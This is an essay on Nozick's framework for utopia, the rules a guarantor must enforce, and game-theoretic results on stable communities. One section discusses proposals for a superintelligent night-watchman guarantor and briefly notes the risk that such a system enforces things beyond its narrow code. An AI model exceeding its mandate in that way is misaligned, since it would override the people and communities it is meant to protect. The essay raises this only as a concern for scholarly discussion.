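# Nozick's framework for utopia and the rules its guarantor must enforce

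## The framework, its communities and its guarantor

The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, proposed a framework for utopia, a society in which people may found communities, join any that will accept them, and change or leave them, and in which nobody may impose an ideal of life on anyone else. Nozick did not say which kind of community is best. He called this framework a meta-utopia, meaning a setting in which people can try many utopias.

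A community here is any group living by its own rules inside the framework, and those rules may be illiberal. Some communities will want their neighbours' land, and some will want to keep their own members from leaving, so a guarantor has to hold all of them to the framework's rules. Nozick spoke of a "central authority", but "guarantor" is broader and covers any body or system that enforces those rules.

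### A second route to the minimal state

The framework comes from the last and least read part of Nozick's book. In *The Cambridge Companion to Nozick's Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Bader and Meadowcroft explain that the book joins three projects: a talk to students about how a state could arise, a long critique of John Rawls's theory of justice, and a paper for a panel on utopia. Most commentators turned first to the critique of Rawls.

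Parts I and II argue from individual rights, which Nozick understood as limits on what anyone may do to a person, even for a greater social good. In Part I, he answered the anarchist objection that every state violates these rights. He argued that people who buy protection from private agencies would end up with a state without intending to, and that this could happen without anyone's rights being violated. It would be a minimal state, also called the night-watchman state, which only protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. In Part II, he argued that any larger state violates rights, so the state may not force some citizens to help others or forbid people things for their own good.

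Nozick opens Part III by acknowledging that the minimal state he has defended looks pale next to the hopes of the great utopian writers, and he asks whether anyone would fight for it. He then starts again from those hopes and argues that they also lead to the minimal state. In a footnote, he says that he leaves the moral arguments for liberty out of Part III to keep its argument independent of the first two parts.

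Part III's independence from the theory of rights matters because those rights are the most contested part of the book. Nozick admitted that he had no precise theory of their moral basis. Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, points out that a reader who rejects the theory of rights must still answer the argument in Part III.

Part III relies on claims about people rather than on rights. The first is that people differ. Nozick listed Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, Hugh Hefner, Gandhi and some thirty others, added "you, and your parents", and asked whether one kind of life could really be best for them all. People also weigh the same goods differently, and since no society can have every good at once, they will want different trade-offs. Finally, people are so complicated that even if one society were best for everyone, nobody could work out its design in advance. Nozick compared the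 attempt to cavemen sitting down to plan the best society for all time. He preferred what he called a filter, in which people try out communities, leave or alter the ones they dislike, and copy the ones that work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* calls this a discovery procedure, and takes the central premise to be our ignorance of what suits us. The framework is Nozick's attempt to apply a formal model of imagined worlds, which any inhabitant may leave, to a world where moving is expensive and neighbours can invade.

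Nozick's argument proceeds in an unusual order for a libertarian. As Bader (2026) puts it in *How to understand the concept of liberal utopia*, Nozick starts from utopia and ends up with liberalism.

### Three communities in a valley

Suppose three communities share a river valley, and one guarantor has authority over all of them. One is a commune of two hundred people who own their farm jointly and divide everything equally. A strict religious town upstream bans a long list of books, prescribes dress and punishes sex outside marriage. In a free-market city downstream, people buy their schooling and their use of the roads, and nobody has a claim on anybody else's income.

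If men from the town attack the commune's fields, the guarantor stops them. If the commune and the city cannot settle a dispute about water, it decides the matter. If the town's elders try to stop a grown woman from leaving for the city, it makes them let her go. But it does not lift the town's ban on books, make the commune let its best earner keep her wages, or make the city feed its poor. It also may not tax the city for the commune's benefit, though the commune is free to share its harvest among its members or give some away.

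Nozick expected a wide variety of communities. His candidates included Israeli kibbutzim, yoga ashrams and the planned settlements of nineteenth-century socialists such as Robert Owen and Charles Fourier, and he assumed that many people would stay where they were. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick* mentions commentators who read the scheme as a kind of federalism, with the minimal state as the federal government and the communities as its states or provinces. The comparison is useful but limited, because a province's laws bind even the people who voted against them, while Nozick's communities are supposed to get their authority from each member's agreement.

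### Why a community may do what a nation may not

That agreement is the first explanation of how the town can ban books when the minimal state can't. People may contract into restrictions that no government may legitimately impose on them. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) says a community may go beyond the limits of the framework as long as it does so consensually. Nozick thought it possible that no community would choose to be libertarian internally.

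Consent to join a community doesn't settle a harder case. Suppose the commune's dentist wants to stay among her friends but opt out of equal sharing. Nozick had argued earlier in the book that people have a right to opt out of a nation's compulsory schemes. Yet he held that the commune may refuse her, even if an exemption would be easy to arrange, because a commune with exemptions may no longer be the kind of group its members wanted. This raises the question of how a commune differs from a nation.

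Nozick first considered cost as an explanation. People put up with the flaws of a package when a better one would cost more than it is worth to them, and perhaps a nation can afford exemptions that would be too expensive for a commune. But he thought cost was only part of the explanation. A commune may refuse an exemption even when it is cheap, or when the dentist offers to pay for it. In a nation, by contrast, the other citizens have to bear the cost of designing their schemes around the people who want to opt out.

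Nozick did not think the difference between communities and nations was that there are many communities and few nations. If nearly everyone wanted to live in a commune, so that no other kind of community could survive, a dentist who wanted to live differently would have nowhere else to go. Nozick thought her rights would still be intact, because she has no right that other people cooperate to make her nonconformity feasible.

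Nozick settled on the difference between a face-to-face community and a nation. In a nation you know that nonconformists exist somewhere, and knowing this may make you miserable, but it does not harm you or violate your rights. In a small community you meet them every day, and how they live changes your immediate surroundings. Nozick thought that a difference in land ownership generally runs parallel to this one. The members of a face-to-face community can own their land jointly and, like any owner, set the rules on it, but the citizens of a nation do not jointly own its territory. If every separate landowner in a country agreed to admit only residents who give some percentage of their income to the poor, the effect would be the same as a law, and Nozick would not object. He didn't expect such an agreement to last, though, because a single owner could break it.

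These two explanations may not justify the same rules. Nozick lists limits on which books may circulate among the rules a community may have, but nobody else is confronted by a book read in private. Being face to face therefore cannot justify the town's ban in that case, though contract or joint ownership can. Most residents of the free-market city are strangers to one another, so if it wanted strict rules, it too would have to base them on contract or title to the land. The argument thus depends heavily on ownership, although, as Bader notes, this part of the book gives no account of property rights of its own.

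Barbara Fried, whose chapter Bader and Meadowcroft summarise, objects to Nozick's distinction between nations and communities. Nozick requires that people be able to opt out of a nation's demands but not of a community's, although the range of communities is limited and may include none that suits a given person. On her reading, Part III protects little more than a minimal possibility of exit. The objection is strongest in the all-communes case, where the dentist can leave her commune only for another one. A defender can answer that the dentist agreed to equal sharing, whereas nobody agrees to be born into a nation. This seems right for people who joined as adults, but it is a much weaker answer for people who were born in the commune.

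Some places, such as the public streets of a small village, are neither private nor jointly owned. Nozick asked whether a majority of the villagers may ban nudity, sex or hand-holding by interracial couples there. A private owner can regulate his own premises, but people cannot easily keep off the street to avoid what offends them. If the majority may require clothes because nakedness offends it, may it also require everyone to wear a badge certifying a gift to the needy, because the sight of people without badges offends it? Nozick also asked where the majority would get such a right, and whether there should be any public places at all. He said that he could not see his way through these issues and raised them "only to leave them". This leaves a real gap, because ordinary towns are far more like this village than like a jointly owned commune, and Nozick gave the guarantor no rule for protecting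 the couple on the street.

### Imperialists, missionaries and existential utopians

Nozick sorted utopians by how they would treat people who don't share their vision of the good society, and only some of them can accept the framework. Imperialists would force everyone into one kind of community. Missionaries want the same result but would use only persuasion. Existential utopians want their favoured kind of community to exist and be viable, so that those who like it can live there, but they don't need it to be universal. Existential utopians can support the framework wholeheartedly. Missionaries can support it too, since they want converts who come freely, though they will not especially admire the variety of communities. Imperialists will oppose it for as long as anyone disagrees with them.

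Nozick acknowledged that an imperialist might argue that someone must permanently impose one pattern of life because it is best even for corrupt people, they will never choose it, and nothing can make them less corrupt starting from where we are. He replied that the people who argue this way are so obviously fallible themselves that few would give them the power. This is a reason to distrust imperialists, but it doesn't show that their premises are false, and Nozick conceded that the view deserved a longer discussion than he gave it.

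He also suspected that the temptation was common. In a 1978 essay described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treated Israel as a fair test of how many people would choose socialism if they had a decent alternative, and noted that about six percent of Israeli adults lived in kibbutzim. He speculated that socialists are drawn to compulsion because they sense that few people will volunteer. His evidence for such a broad claim is thin, since it covers only one country and one form of socialism.

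Several critics have thought that stopping imperialists brings back the moral arguments that Part III was supposed to do without. Bader replies that the framework rules out imperialist behaviour, not imperialist communities. A religious town may live under its own law and preach that the whole valley should do the same, but it must not send its militia to impose that law. Bader argues that everyone's wishes about their own community can in principle be satisfied together, while wishes about how other people must live cannot. If utopia has to be best for each of us, the second kind of wish has to give way, and no theory of rights is needed to reach that result. This is a good reply, but an imperialist can still deny that utopia has to be best for each person by that person's own standards. The guarantor then has no argument left that the imperialist accepts, so it has to be strong enough to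 stop imperialists without their agreement.

### A superintelligence in the role

Some writers now propose giving the guarantor's job to a superintelligence (ASI), an AI system far more capable than humans in nearly every field. In an early version of the idea, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested building a powerful but limited AI to keep things on the planet under control while people work out how to get a good future from more advanced systems. The essay *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* applies Nozick's night watchman to world politics. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the ASI would tell Russia that the attack would fail, and if Russia went ahead anyway, it would destroy the weapons without hurting anyone. No existing state could do that to a nuclear power. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from the research group Forethought, considers a future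 in which people have settled other stars and live in very different societies. News of a conquest might take millions of years to reach neighbouring galaxies, so punishing it afterwards would be useless. Every departing probe would therefore carry an ASI able to prevent the crime on the spot. Both proposals are attractive because they offer enforcement that no human government could manage. The worry is that a system with that much power could also enforce things outside its narrow code, and Forethought would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees against this.

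A mistake in this guarantor's instructions would matter far more than a mistake in an ordinary statute. People have always been able to evade a bad law or wait for the government behind it to weaken, but they could not count on either under a guarantor like this. The question is therefore which rules it must enforce for the framework to survive.

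## Nozick's model of stable associations

Nozick derived the framework from a thought experiment that has no guarantor and doesn't need one. A guarantor may have to act wherever the real world differs from the thought experiment.

Nozick starts from the phrase "the best of all possible worlds" and asks whom such a world would be best for. He answers that it would be best for each person who lives in it, and he uses the thought experiment to work out what that world would have to be like.

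### Imagining a world and leaving it

Nozick supposes that you can create a world by imagining it. It need not contain everyone now alive, and it may contain people who never lived. Every rational creature in your world has the same power. They may stay, or they may imagine worlds of their own and move there, and the inhabitants of those worlds may do the same. If they leave, your world goes on without them, and you may abandon it too. Nozick asks whether people would go on creating and leaving worlds forever, or whether some worlds would keep all their original inhabitants.

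Let Thousand Nations Bloom's *Robert Nozick's Framework For Utopia* (2009), a post on a blog about competing governments, identifies two assumptions in this model, that leaving a world takes no effort or sacrifice and that creating one doesn't either. The second, which is easy to overlook, means that a person whom everybody else would rather live without can still imagine a new world to move to.

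Nozick calls a world an association if all its rational inhabitants may leave for any other world they can imagine whose inhabitants have the same freedom. If some inhabitants may not emigrate to some of the associations they can imagine, the world is an "east-berlin", named after the city whose wall still kept people in when he was writing. An east-berlin may be comfortable, and it may block only some moves. For example, the religious town in the valley is an east-berlin if its elders let women move to the commune but not to the city.

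An association is stable if none of its members can imagine another association that they would rather belong to and that they believe would itself be stable. The last condition is needed because almost anyone can imagine a world in which everybody else waits on them. That world is no real alternative, because the servants would use their freedom to leave.

Bader takes stability to be necessary and sufficient for a world to be a utopia. He adds that the members judge by their own standards, that their preferences stay fixed during the comparison, and that they compare only institutions. A utopia in this sense could still be miserable for other reasons, such as its climate. Nozick conceded that some of these worlds would not be desirable, since all of a world's inhabitants might accept an atrocious principle.

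The model has an obvious loophole. You could imagine people who want nothing more than to live in your world as your slaves, and they would never leave. Nozick therefore bans any description from which it follows logically that the inhabitants most want to live in that world, or most want to live with a certain kind of person and obey him. An imaginer could get round this by giving people a childhood that, according to some theory of conditioning, will produce the right desires. So Nozick also bans descriptions from which the imaginer knows that such desires will follow causally. This second ban covers only effects the imaginer knows about, because he can't exploit the others.

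Nozick expected further loopholes and proposed to close each one as somebody thought of it. This is untidy, but he had a reason to exclude these desires beyond protecting his result, since contentment that someone has designed into you is poor evidence that your world is good. Bader suggests a simpler device: generating the populations at random so that nobody can rig them. Real communities face no ban on shaping desires, and they shape those of every child they raise.

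The bans allow general principles. You may imagine a world whose inhabitants all believe in equal shares, even if equal shares would benefit you greatly. But every inhabitant must accept the principle, because any dissenter would leave for a world of people who share his own.

### Bidding for members

You can't be an absolute monarch in a stable association. Your exploited subjects would be better off in a world containing all of them but not you, so they would go there. The same reasoning applies to any number of exploiters. Nozick concludes that a stable association has no subgroup whose members would all be better off in an association of their own.

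In a footnote, he connected this condition to the core, a concept from game theory. The core is the set of divisions of a group's gains that no subgroup could improve on for all its members by leaving. A subgroup that could do so "blocks" the division. Economists had already proved that competitive market outcomes always lie in the core, and Nozick hoped for similar results about his worlds. But he warned that his model was more complicated and that their theorems did not carry over directly. A subgroup that could do better might also stay, because its members could not agree on how to divide the gains.

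He then asks what each member of a stable association would receive. Suppose you have imagined a world, and its other inhabitants are deciding whether to stay with you or move to an otherwise identical world without you. This is the same decision as whether to admit you if they already lived there without you. In both cases, they won't accept terms on which you take more from them than you bring. If v(N) is what the whole group produces and v(N − i) is what it would produce without member i, then i can get at most v(N) − v(N − i), which economists call i's marginal contribution.

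Nozick argues that you need not accept less than this either. If one association offers you less than you are worth to it, another that values you equally can gain by offering slightly more, and a third can outbid the second. The associations can't collude to keep the offers low, because you can always imagine another bidder. They are like firms competing for a worker. Nozick concludes that in every stable association each person receives their marginal contribution, unless all its members have agreed on another principle of distribution.

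### A test with three people

This conclusion is too strong, as a small example shows. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each produce nothing alone, but any two of them together produce 120 units of a good, which they can divide as they like. Whether all three can form a stable association depends on how much they produce as a trio.

If the trio also produces 120, the third person adds nothing, and no division is stable. If they split it equally, each gets 40, and Ann and Ben can leave together and take 60 each. Cara, who now has nothing, can offer Ann 70 and keep 50. That leaves Ben with nothing, so he can offer Cara 60 and keep 60, and then Ann can make an offer in turn. This can happen with any division of the 120, because somebody gets something, so the other two have less than 120 between them and could do better as a pair.

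For a division to be safe, each of the three pairs must be getting at least 120. Adding up the three pairs counts everyone twice, so twice the total must be at least 360, and the total must be at least 180. Below 180, the core is empty. At exactly 180, it contains only the division that gives each person 60. Above 180, many divisions are safe.

Now let the trio produce 210. Without Ann, the other two would produce 120, so Ann's marginal contribution is 90. Ben's and Cara's are also 90. Paying all three 90 would take 270, but they have only 210 to share.

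| Output of all three | Marginal contribution of each | Sum of the three | Divisions that no pair can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 150 | 30 | 90 | none |
| 180 | 60 | 180 | 60, 60, 60 only |
| 210 | 90 | 270 | many, including 70, 70, 70 and 90, 60, 60 |

So Nozick's result holds in this example only when the trio produces exactly 180. If it produces less, the trio has no stable division. If it produces more, no member can get more than their marginal contribution, and not all of them can get that much.

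Adding more bidders would not make the result hold. If there are many people like these three, and no other size of group produces more per head than a trio, a trio that gives one member 90 leaves the other two with 60 each. Three people getting 60 in different trios could then form their own and get 70 each. Competition therefore pushes everyone towards the average of 70, and nobody can secure 90. Members' marginal contributions add up to exactly what the group produces only under special conditions, such as constant returns to scale, where doubling the members doubles the output.

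Nozick said that his argument was intuitive and that he was offering no formal proof. Half of it is correct. In any division that no subgroup can block, nobody takes more than they add, which is enough to rule out the absolute monarch. But if three people have 210 to share, they could take 70 each, or Ann could take 90 and the other two 60 each. Both are possible under free exit, so the choice between them has to be settled some other way, such as by bargaining or a shared principle.

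### Does anything stable exist?

Nozick asked whether any stable worlds exist, and gave a case in which none do. Suppose that, above some size, a community of *n* members produces *n*² units of utility and divides them equally. Ten people produce 100 and get 10 each, while eleven produce 121 and get 11 each. Everyone gains from every new arrival, so people keep leaving each community for a larger one, and no finite community is stable. Nothing in his assumptions excludes this case. The community also can't give every member their marginal contribution. In a community of ten, each member adds 19 units, so giving everyone that amount would take 190 units, but the community produces only 100.

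Nozick also considered what would happen if people always moved to the world that valued them most. A group would then be stable only if it valued each of its members more than any other group would, and he saw no guarantee that such groups exist, let alone one for everybody. Comparing a group only with other stable groups would help, but he recognised that this would make the definition of stability circular. He remarked that game theorists had only partly solved similar problems.

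Bader thinks the circularity is harmless. A world is stable if there is nothing better, or if everything better is unstable because there is something better still that is stable, and so on. He admits that one can't always write this condition out in full. The example with 120 units suggests that the problem is more serious than he allows. Suppose Ann and Ben have 60 each, and Cara offers Ann 70. Ann may refuse because she expects Ben to lure Cara away again. If everyone reasons like this, the pair can last, but only because people expect the offers that would break it to fail. The pair could just as well have been Ben and Cara, and whoever is left out has nothing and can easily imagine something better.

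Nozick hoped that human nature would make associations stable. People often gain more from a community than the others give up by including them, since belonging to a normal social network is worth a great deal and takes little from anyone. He thought that for this reason nobody would choose to be the "queen bee" of a world of inferiors who depended on them, and that people would prefer company as talented as themselves in different ways. This is plausible for many people, but it is a psychological claim and does not prove that stable groups exist.

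Game theorists have since studied a closely related problem, called hedonic games, in which people sort themselves into groups and each person cares only about who else is in their own group. Communities resemble these games more than they resemble a division of money, because people choose them largely for the company and the way of life. A partition of everyone into groups is core stable if no set of people would all strictly prefer to form a new group together.

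Woeginger (2012), in *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation*, gives an example with three people in which no partition is core stable. With the same trio, Ann would most like to live with Ben, Ben with Cara, and Cara with Ann. Each ranks living with the other person second, living alone third, and living with both last. If Ann and Ben pair up, Ben leaves for Cara. Cara then leaves Ben for Ann, and Ann leaves Cara for Ben. If all three live together, each would rather be alone, and if all three live alone, any two of them would rather pair up. The instability comes entirely from their preferences about whom to live with, since there is no money to bargain over and nobody wants to exploit anybody.

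Other patterns of preference do guarantee a stable partition. One exists when everyone agrees on how good each possible group is, because the best group can form first, then the best group among the people who remain, and so on. One also exists when people see each other as friends or enemies and care first about having as many friends as possible in their group, then about having few enemies. The same is true if they care first about avoiding enemies, though Woeginger notes that stable partitions are then much harder to find. *Existence of Stability in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games* (2012) lists a condition that comes close to Nozick's groups of people who value each other most. Roughly, any set of people must contain a group whose members either can do no better within that set or could do better only with someone who is already content. Preferences like Ann's, Ben's and Cara's fail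 this condition.

Even when a stable arrangement exists, people may not reach it by moving whenever they see something better. Woeginger describes a case with four men and four women, who can form 24 different sets of couples, five of them stable. The obvious procedure is to find a man and a woman who prefer each other to their partners, put them together, pair off the two people they left, and repeat. From sixteen of the 24 starting points, this procedure cycles forever. A well-known algorithm always finds a stable set of couples, but everyone has to follow it. This is awkward for Nozick's filter, because free movement alone may never sort people into communities they want to stay in.

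How much this damages the framework depends on what one expects from it. If utopia means a final state in which everyone has settled in the best community they can imagine, these results show there may be no such state. Nozick did not promise one for the real world. He expected communities to grow and decline, and he said he was replacing the end state of other utopias with a process. That process can be valuable even if it never reaches a stable state, but then its value must come from something other than stability.

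### Four differences from the real world

Nozick listed four ways the actual world differs from the model. The first is that we cannot create the people we would like to live with. If a certain kind of monastery takes a hundred people to run and only thirty want to live in one, it will not exist, whereas in the model, imagining the other seventy would bring them into existence. He thought a wide range of communities would still let more people come close to the life they want than a single kind would.

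No guarantor can supply the missing seventy people, but it must stop the monastery from recruiting them by force or holding on to members who want to leave, which is a temptation for a community short of people. It must also keep people free to found new communities. Nozick held that nobody may forbid a new community on the ground that it would be bad for the people who join.

The second difference is that real communities can affect each other in more ways. In the model, one association can affect another only by attracting its members. In the valley, the town can also send its militia against the commune, or dam the river above the city. This is why the guarantor has to stop invasions and settle disputes.

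Leaving does not solve this kind of problem. If the town's dam dries up the city's water, the city's residents gain nothing by forming a different city on the same river. Effects on outsiders also complicate stability, because whether a group gains by breaking away now depends on how everyone else is arranged. *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities* (2025) studies groups of this sort and identifies a condition on preferences that guarantees a non-empty core, but it also gives a case in which the core is empty. A guarantor therefore needs some way of deciding conflicts between communities, because it can't count on free movement to remove them.

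The third difference is that information and moving are free in the model but not in reality. People have to find out which communities exist and what they are like, and then they have to get there. Finding out can be very hard. Each member of the commune of two hundred belongs to 2¹⁹⁹ possible groups drawn from the commune alone, a number with sixty digits. Nobody could look through them all, and there may be no good shortcut. *Solving Four Open Problems about Core Stability in Altruistic Hedonic Games* (2025) considers people who also care how satisfied their friends are. In one version of this model, even checking whether a given grouping is core stable is coNP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Results like this concern the hardest cases, and real people don't search every possible group. They visit a few places and copy their friends, so they may stay in a community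 because they have missed a better one.

Moving costs can also hold together an arrangement that people would otherwise abandon. In the trio that produces 120 and gives each member 40, any two members could leave and get 60 each, a gain of 20. If moving costs each of them 25, they stay. *Quantifying Core Stability Relaxations in Hedonic Games* (2024) discusses a similar, weaker kind of stability, in which a group leaves only if every member would improve their position by more than a factor of *k*. With *k* set at 1.5, the equal split of 120 becomes stable, because no pair can raise both members above 60.

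The guarantor can punish communities that lie about themselves to attract members, and it can enforce the terms on which people joined. Nozick did not want it to do much more, and he rejected compulsory information programmes and waiting periods for people who want to join a new community. It is harder to say whether the guarantor should help people pay for a move, since someone else would have to bear the cost.

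Nozick's fourth difference is that some communities will keep their members ignorant of the alternatives so that they don't leave. This makes it necessary to enforce the right to leave. He also thought that children must learn about other ways of life, but left open how.

The fourth difference complicates the religious town's ban on books. Suppose the banned books include every description of life in the city. The ban may then be both a restriction that the adults accepted when they joined and a way of keeping their neighbours and children from finding out that they could leave. If the guarantor leaves the ban alone, the right to leave may become worthless to some people. If it lifts the ban, it changes the town's internal rules. A guarantor that protects only the physical freedom to leave avoids this choice, but it lets the town keep people from learning that they could leave, which is what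 worried Nozick.

### When staying counts as evidence

Because of these differences, a community in which everyone stays is not necessarily a utopia for its members. Bader repairs the definition by requiring that people stay without coercion and that they would still stay if moving cost nothing. We can infer that they think their community is the best available only if both conditions hold.

This is the right repair, but it makes stability much harder to observe. Suppose nobody has left the religious town for twenty years. Its people may love it, or they may be afraid of the elders, or they may be unable to sell their houses. The guarantor can remove the elders' threats, but it cannot remove the loss involved in leaving family and friends, so it can never run the test that the definition calls for. Bader's two conditions also don't make clear how to treat ignorance. A woman who has never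 heard of the city is not staying because of a threat. One can call her ignorance a cost of moving, but this overlooks the possibility that the town kept her ignorant on purpose.

Nozick warned against assuming that the guarantor should bring the real world as close to the model as possible. When some conditions of an ideal are out of reach, satisfying as many of the others as possible may make things worse, and it may be better to deliberately break one to compensate. Easy exit, for example, would break up the trio that shares 120 equally and leave one of the three with nothing. Nozick thought his other arguments made a case for preferring the framework to arrangements further from the model, but he did not claim to have established that it was preferable.

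## Whether the framework supports only a minimal state

Even if the framework is preferable to its rivals, its guarantor need not be a minimal state. Nozick wrote that the framework and the minimal state are "equivalent". If he was right, the guarantor's list of rules is already complete. But Bader points out that Nozick never explains how his discussion of utopia supports this conclusion. Bader finds three possible arguments for it: that the minimal state is inspiring, that all utopians can accept it, and that it is the best means of reaching utopia.

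### Whom the minimal state inspires

Nozick uses the argument from inspiration to answer his own worry that nobody would fight for something as modest as the minimal state. In his model of imagined worlds, the worlds that last are utopias, and utopias are inspiring. The minimal state is the closest real counterpart of the model, so it should inspire people too.

The commune's members may well find their own commune inspiring, but it is harder to see why they should be inspired by a body that also protects the free-market city. People who value variety or choice will be glad that the valley offers everyone three ways of life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that some people may take pleasure in seeing others flourish in ways they would never choose themselves. But the elders of the religious town may care about none of this and regard the valley's variety as proof that most of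 their neighbours are wrong. Part III was supposed to work without favouring any view of the good life, and Bader can't find a reason for being inspired that doesn't depend on such a view.

The argument also fails to single out the minimal state. A country that taxes its citizens to pay for hospitals can still contain monasteries and communes that people are free to join and leave. Nozick would have to show that a minimal state is more inspiring than such a country, and he doesn't try. Bader keeps only a modest version of the argument, as a reply to people who find the minimal state drab. This seems fair, but a guarantor could do much more than Nozick allowed and still be inspiring in the same way.

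### Common ground for all utopians

Nozick thought that utopians who agree on little else could agree on the framework, at least eventually. Each utopian believes that good and rational people would freely choose the pattern of life he favours. So each must think that the framework would suit a society of good people, who would use their freedom to live as he recommends. Most utopians also expect people to become good at some point, so most should eventually accept the framework.

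Bader develops this into a stronger argument. Suppose the valley's guarantor requires every community to run a free school. The rule changes nothing if every community wants one anyway, but if the city's residents would rather buy their own schooling, it denies them the community they think best. Any rule about the internal life of communities either changes nothing or keeps someone from the community they think best. So if everyone already lived in the community they thought best, even a very powerful government would have nothing to do beyond the functions of a minimal state. Bader concludes that nobody should oppose the minimal state in principle, and that critics can only say we aren't ready for it, because people don't yet want the right things.

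This is the best of the three arguments, but it concerns only what happens once everyone has reached utopia. A rule that is unnecessary then can still be needed to get them there.

The argument also depends on which wishes count. A woman in the religious town may want both her own town and the city to be devout. She may also want a guarantor with the power to make the city devout. Bader counts only her wish about her own town, which doesn't conflict with a city-dweller's wish for a godless city because it concerns a different place. Her wish for a devout city does conflict with his. Wishes about the guarantor clash in the same way, since everyone in the valley has to share one. If utopia has to be best for each person, only people's wishes for their own communities can count. Bader calls these wishes "self-regarding first-order preferences" and argues that they form the largest non-arbitrary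 set of preferences that can in principle all be satisfied together.

Even self-regarding wishes, those about a person's own community, can all come true only if enough people want compatible things. In the earlier example, Ann most wants to live with Ben, Ben with Cara, and Cara with Ann, so their wishes can't all come true. Bader avoids this case by counting only preferences about institutions, such as how a community holds its land or chooses its leaders. But institutions need people to run them. The thirty people who want a monastery for a hundred have a preference about institutions, and they still won't get it. The weaker half of Bader's claim survives, since no rule of the minimal state is to blame when the thirty are disappointed. A guarantor could help them only by conscripting seventy others, who would then be living in a community they did not want.

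### Excluding imperialists without a theory of rights

The framework must stop imperialists, who would force everyone into one kind of community. Eric Mack, reviewing the book in the magazine *Reason* in 1975, objected that Nozick's argument therefore admits only utopians whose ideal does not include coercion, and so depends on the same commitment to voluntary action as natural-rights theory. The philosopher Simon Hailwood made a similar charge. If they are right, a reader who rejects Nozick's theory of rights can also dismiss Part III.

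Bader answers them with the point about compatible wishes. If the town's militia forces the city to become devout, the valley stops being best for each person in it, and one can see this without knowing whether anybody's rights were violated. On Bader's view, the city-dwellers' wishes don't outrank a town elder's, because his wish about his own town counts exactly as much as theirs about their city. Bader excludes the elder's further wish about how the city-dwellers should live, since including wishes of that kind would make it impossible to satisfy everyone.

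Mack himself later suggested a different answer in the Stanford Encyclopedia. Since nobody knows which communities are best, sensible utopians will want a good procedure for finding out, and a good procedure excludes conquest. He considers the objection that a contest without rules would be more informative because it would also reveal which communities can defend themselves. He replies that the framework does test this, since imperialists still exist and everyone else has to discover how to cooperate against them. A simpler reply is that war tests a community's ability to fight, which tells us very little about whether anyone would like living there.

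Bader's answer is stronger because it doesn't depend on how much we know. It still rests on the premise that utopia has to be best for each person by that person's own standards, which Bader treats as part of what "the best possible world" means. A critic could say that this is already a moral premise, because it gives every person an equal claim to be satisfied. The critic has a point, but many people who reject Nozick's view of taxation and property could accept this premise. Nozick therefore needs far less moral theory in Part III than Mack supposed, though he probably needs some.

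Mark Fowler objected from the other side in *Stability and Utopia*, a hostile critique of the whole argument. He argued that a minimal state forces its own ideals on the communities under it. People in the valley can't choose their guarantor, even though they can choose their community. The elders have to live under a guarantor that puts peace and free movement above the salvation of the city, although they regard this ranking as a terrible mistake.

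Bader concedes that every guarantor imposes something on people who would have preferred a different one, and that having no guarantor disappoints everyone except the anarchists. He claims only that the minimal state's ideals are compatible with whatever people want for their own communities. Nozick answered a similar charge earlier in the book by arguing that a rule with an independent justification isn't unfair merely because it suits some people better than others. In Part III, that justification can't be a theory of rights, so it has to be Bader's point about compatibility. This is enough to explain to the elders why the guarantor stops their militia, but it doesn't make the guarantor neutral.

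### A ceiling without a floor

The argument from common ground limits what the guarantor may do in utopia without showing that it must do anything, which Bader calls an upper bound without a lower bound. The argument leaves open whether the valley would be better off with no state, or with what Nozick called an ultraminimal state, which has a monopoly on force but protects only those who pay for protection.

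The political theorist Chandran Kukathas argues that the utopia Nozick wanted is achievable only without a state. *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, a post on the blog Natural Rights Libertarian, sets out his case. A minimal state has to collect taxes, which could destroy a community that produces little surplus. It also has to decide how easy it should be to leave a community, and it may decide badly. Kukathas also thinks that a state can never be merely a framework, because it will offer its own way of life and have the power to tax and reshape society in its own interests.

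Mark Friedman, who writes the blog, replies that Kukathas has missed how Nozick justified the minimal state. Nozick had argued in Part I that people who respected one another's rights would arrive at such a state through free choices, so anarchists have no moral ground for rejecting it. Friedman adds that he knows of no territory where an orderly anarchy protects people's rights today. The first reply relies on Part I to justify the minimal state, although Part III was meant to stand without it. The second is more useful here because it needs no theory of rights. The commune can't remain anyone's utopia if the town can seize its fields. If nobody else can reliably stop the town, the valley needs a guarantor that will. But this second reply is a claim about how people behave, and it might support more protection in one valley than in another.

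The missing floor matters most for property. Nozick says that the central authority should prevent communities from seizing one another's "persons or assets", but the argument from common ground doesn't establish who owns what. Suppose the town's men enter a field that the commune has farmed for twenty years, and claim that the commune's founders stole it from their parents. The guarantor can't tell whether they are invading the field or recovering stolen property until it knows who owns it.

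No rule of ownership is neutral between communities, either. If land belongs to whoever settled it first, people who want to found a community later have to buy land from those already there. If every person has a claim to an equal share of land, new communities are easier to found, but old ones may have to give up some of theirs. Both rules let each community live as it likes on the land it has, so the argument gives no reason to prefer either. Part II doesn't settle the matter because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, Nozick never spelled out there how people justly acquire and transfer property.

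In letters to the *New York Review of Books* in May 1975, Wirth and Peter Singer agreed that the history of force and fraud behind existing property is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to put Nozick's theory into practice. Singer, a utilitarian, wanted to distribute property according to the effects on welfare, regardless of its history. A guarantor could adopt that rule, but it would then be redistributing wealth, which Nozick's minimal state may not do.

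Bader finds other gaps in the argument. It has trouble ruling out killing or brainwashing dissatisfied people, and it conflicts with Nozick's view that a contract can bind someone to stay in a community. It rules out forcing people to live in communities they don't want, but does much less to rule out coercion within a community they do want.

### Design devices and filter devices

The argument that the minimal state is the best means to utopia starts from how little we know. Nozick distinguishes two ways of producing something good. With a design device, somebody works out one description of the best society and patterns everything on it. A filter device starts with many alternatives and eliminates most of them. The result depends on which alternatives go in and on what the filter rejects.

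Filters suit people who can't describe the best community but can recognise some faults they want to exclude. The filter can also improve as it runs. Once people have lived in a good commune, they are harder to please, and the next founders can start from what worked there. People also keep records, so if the commune fails in a drought, somebody can try it again when the rain returns. In biological evolution, an eliminated mutation can't easily be brought back.

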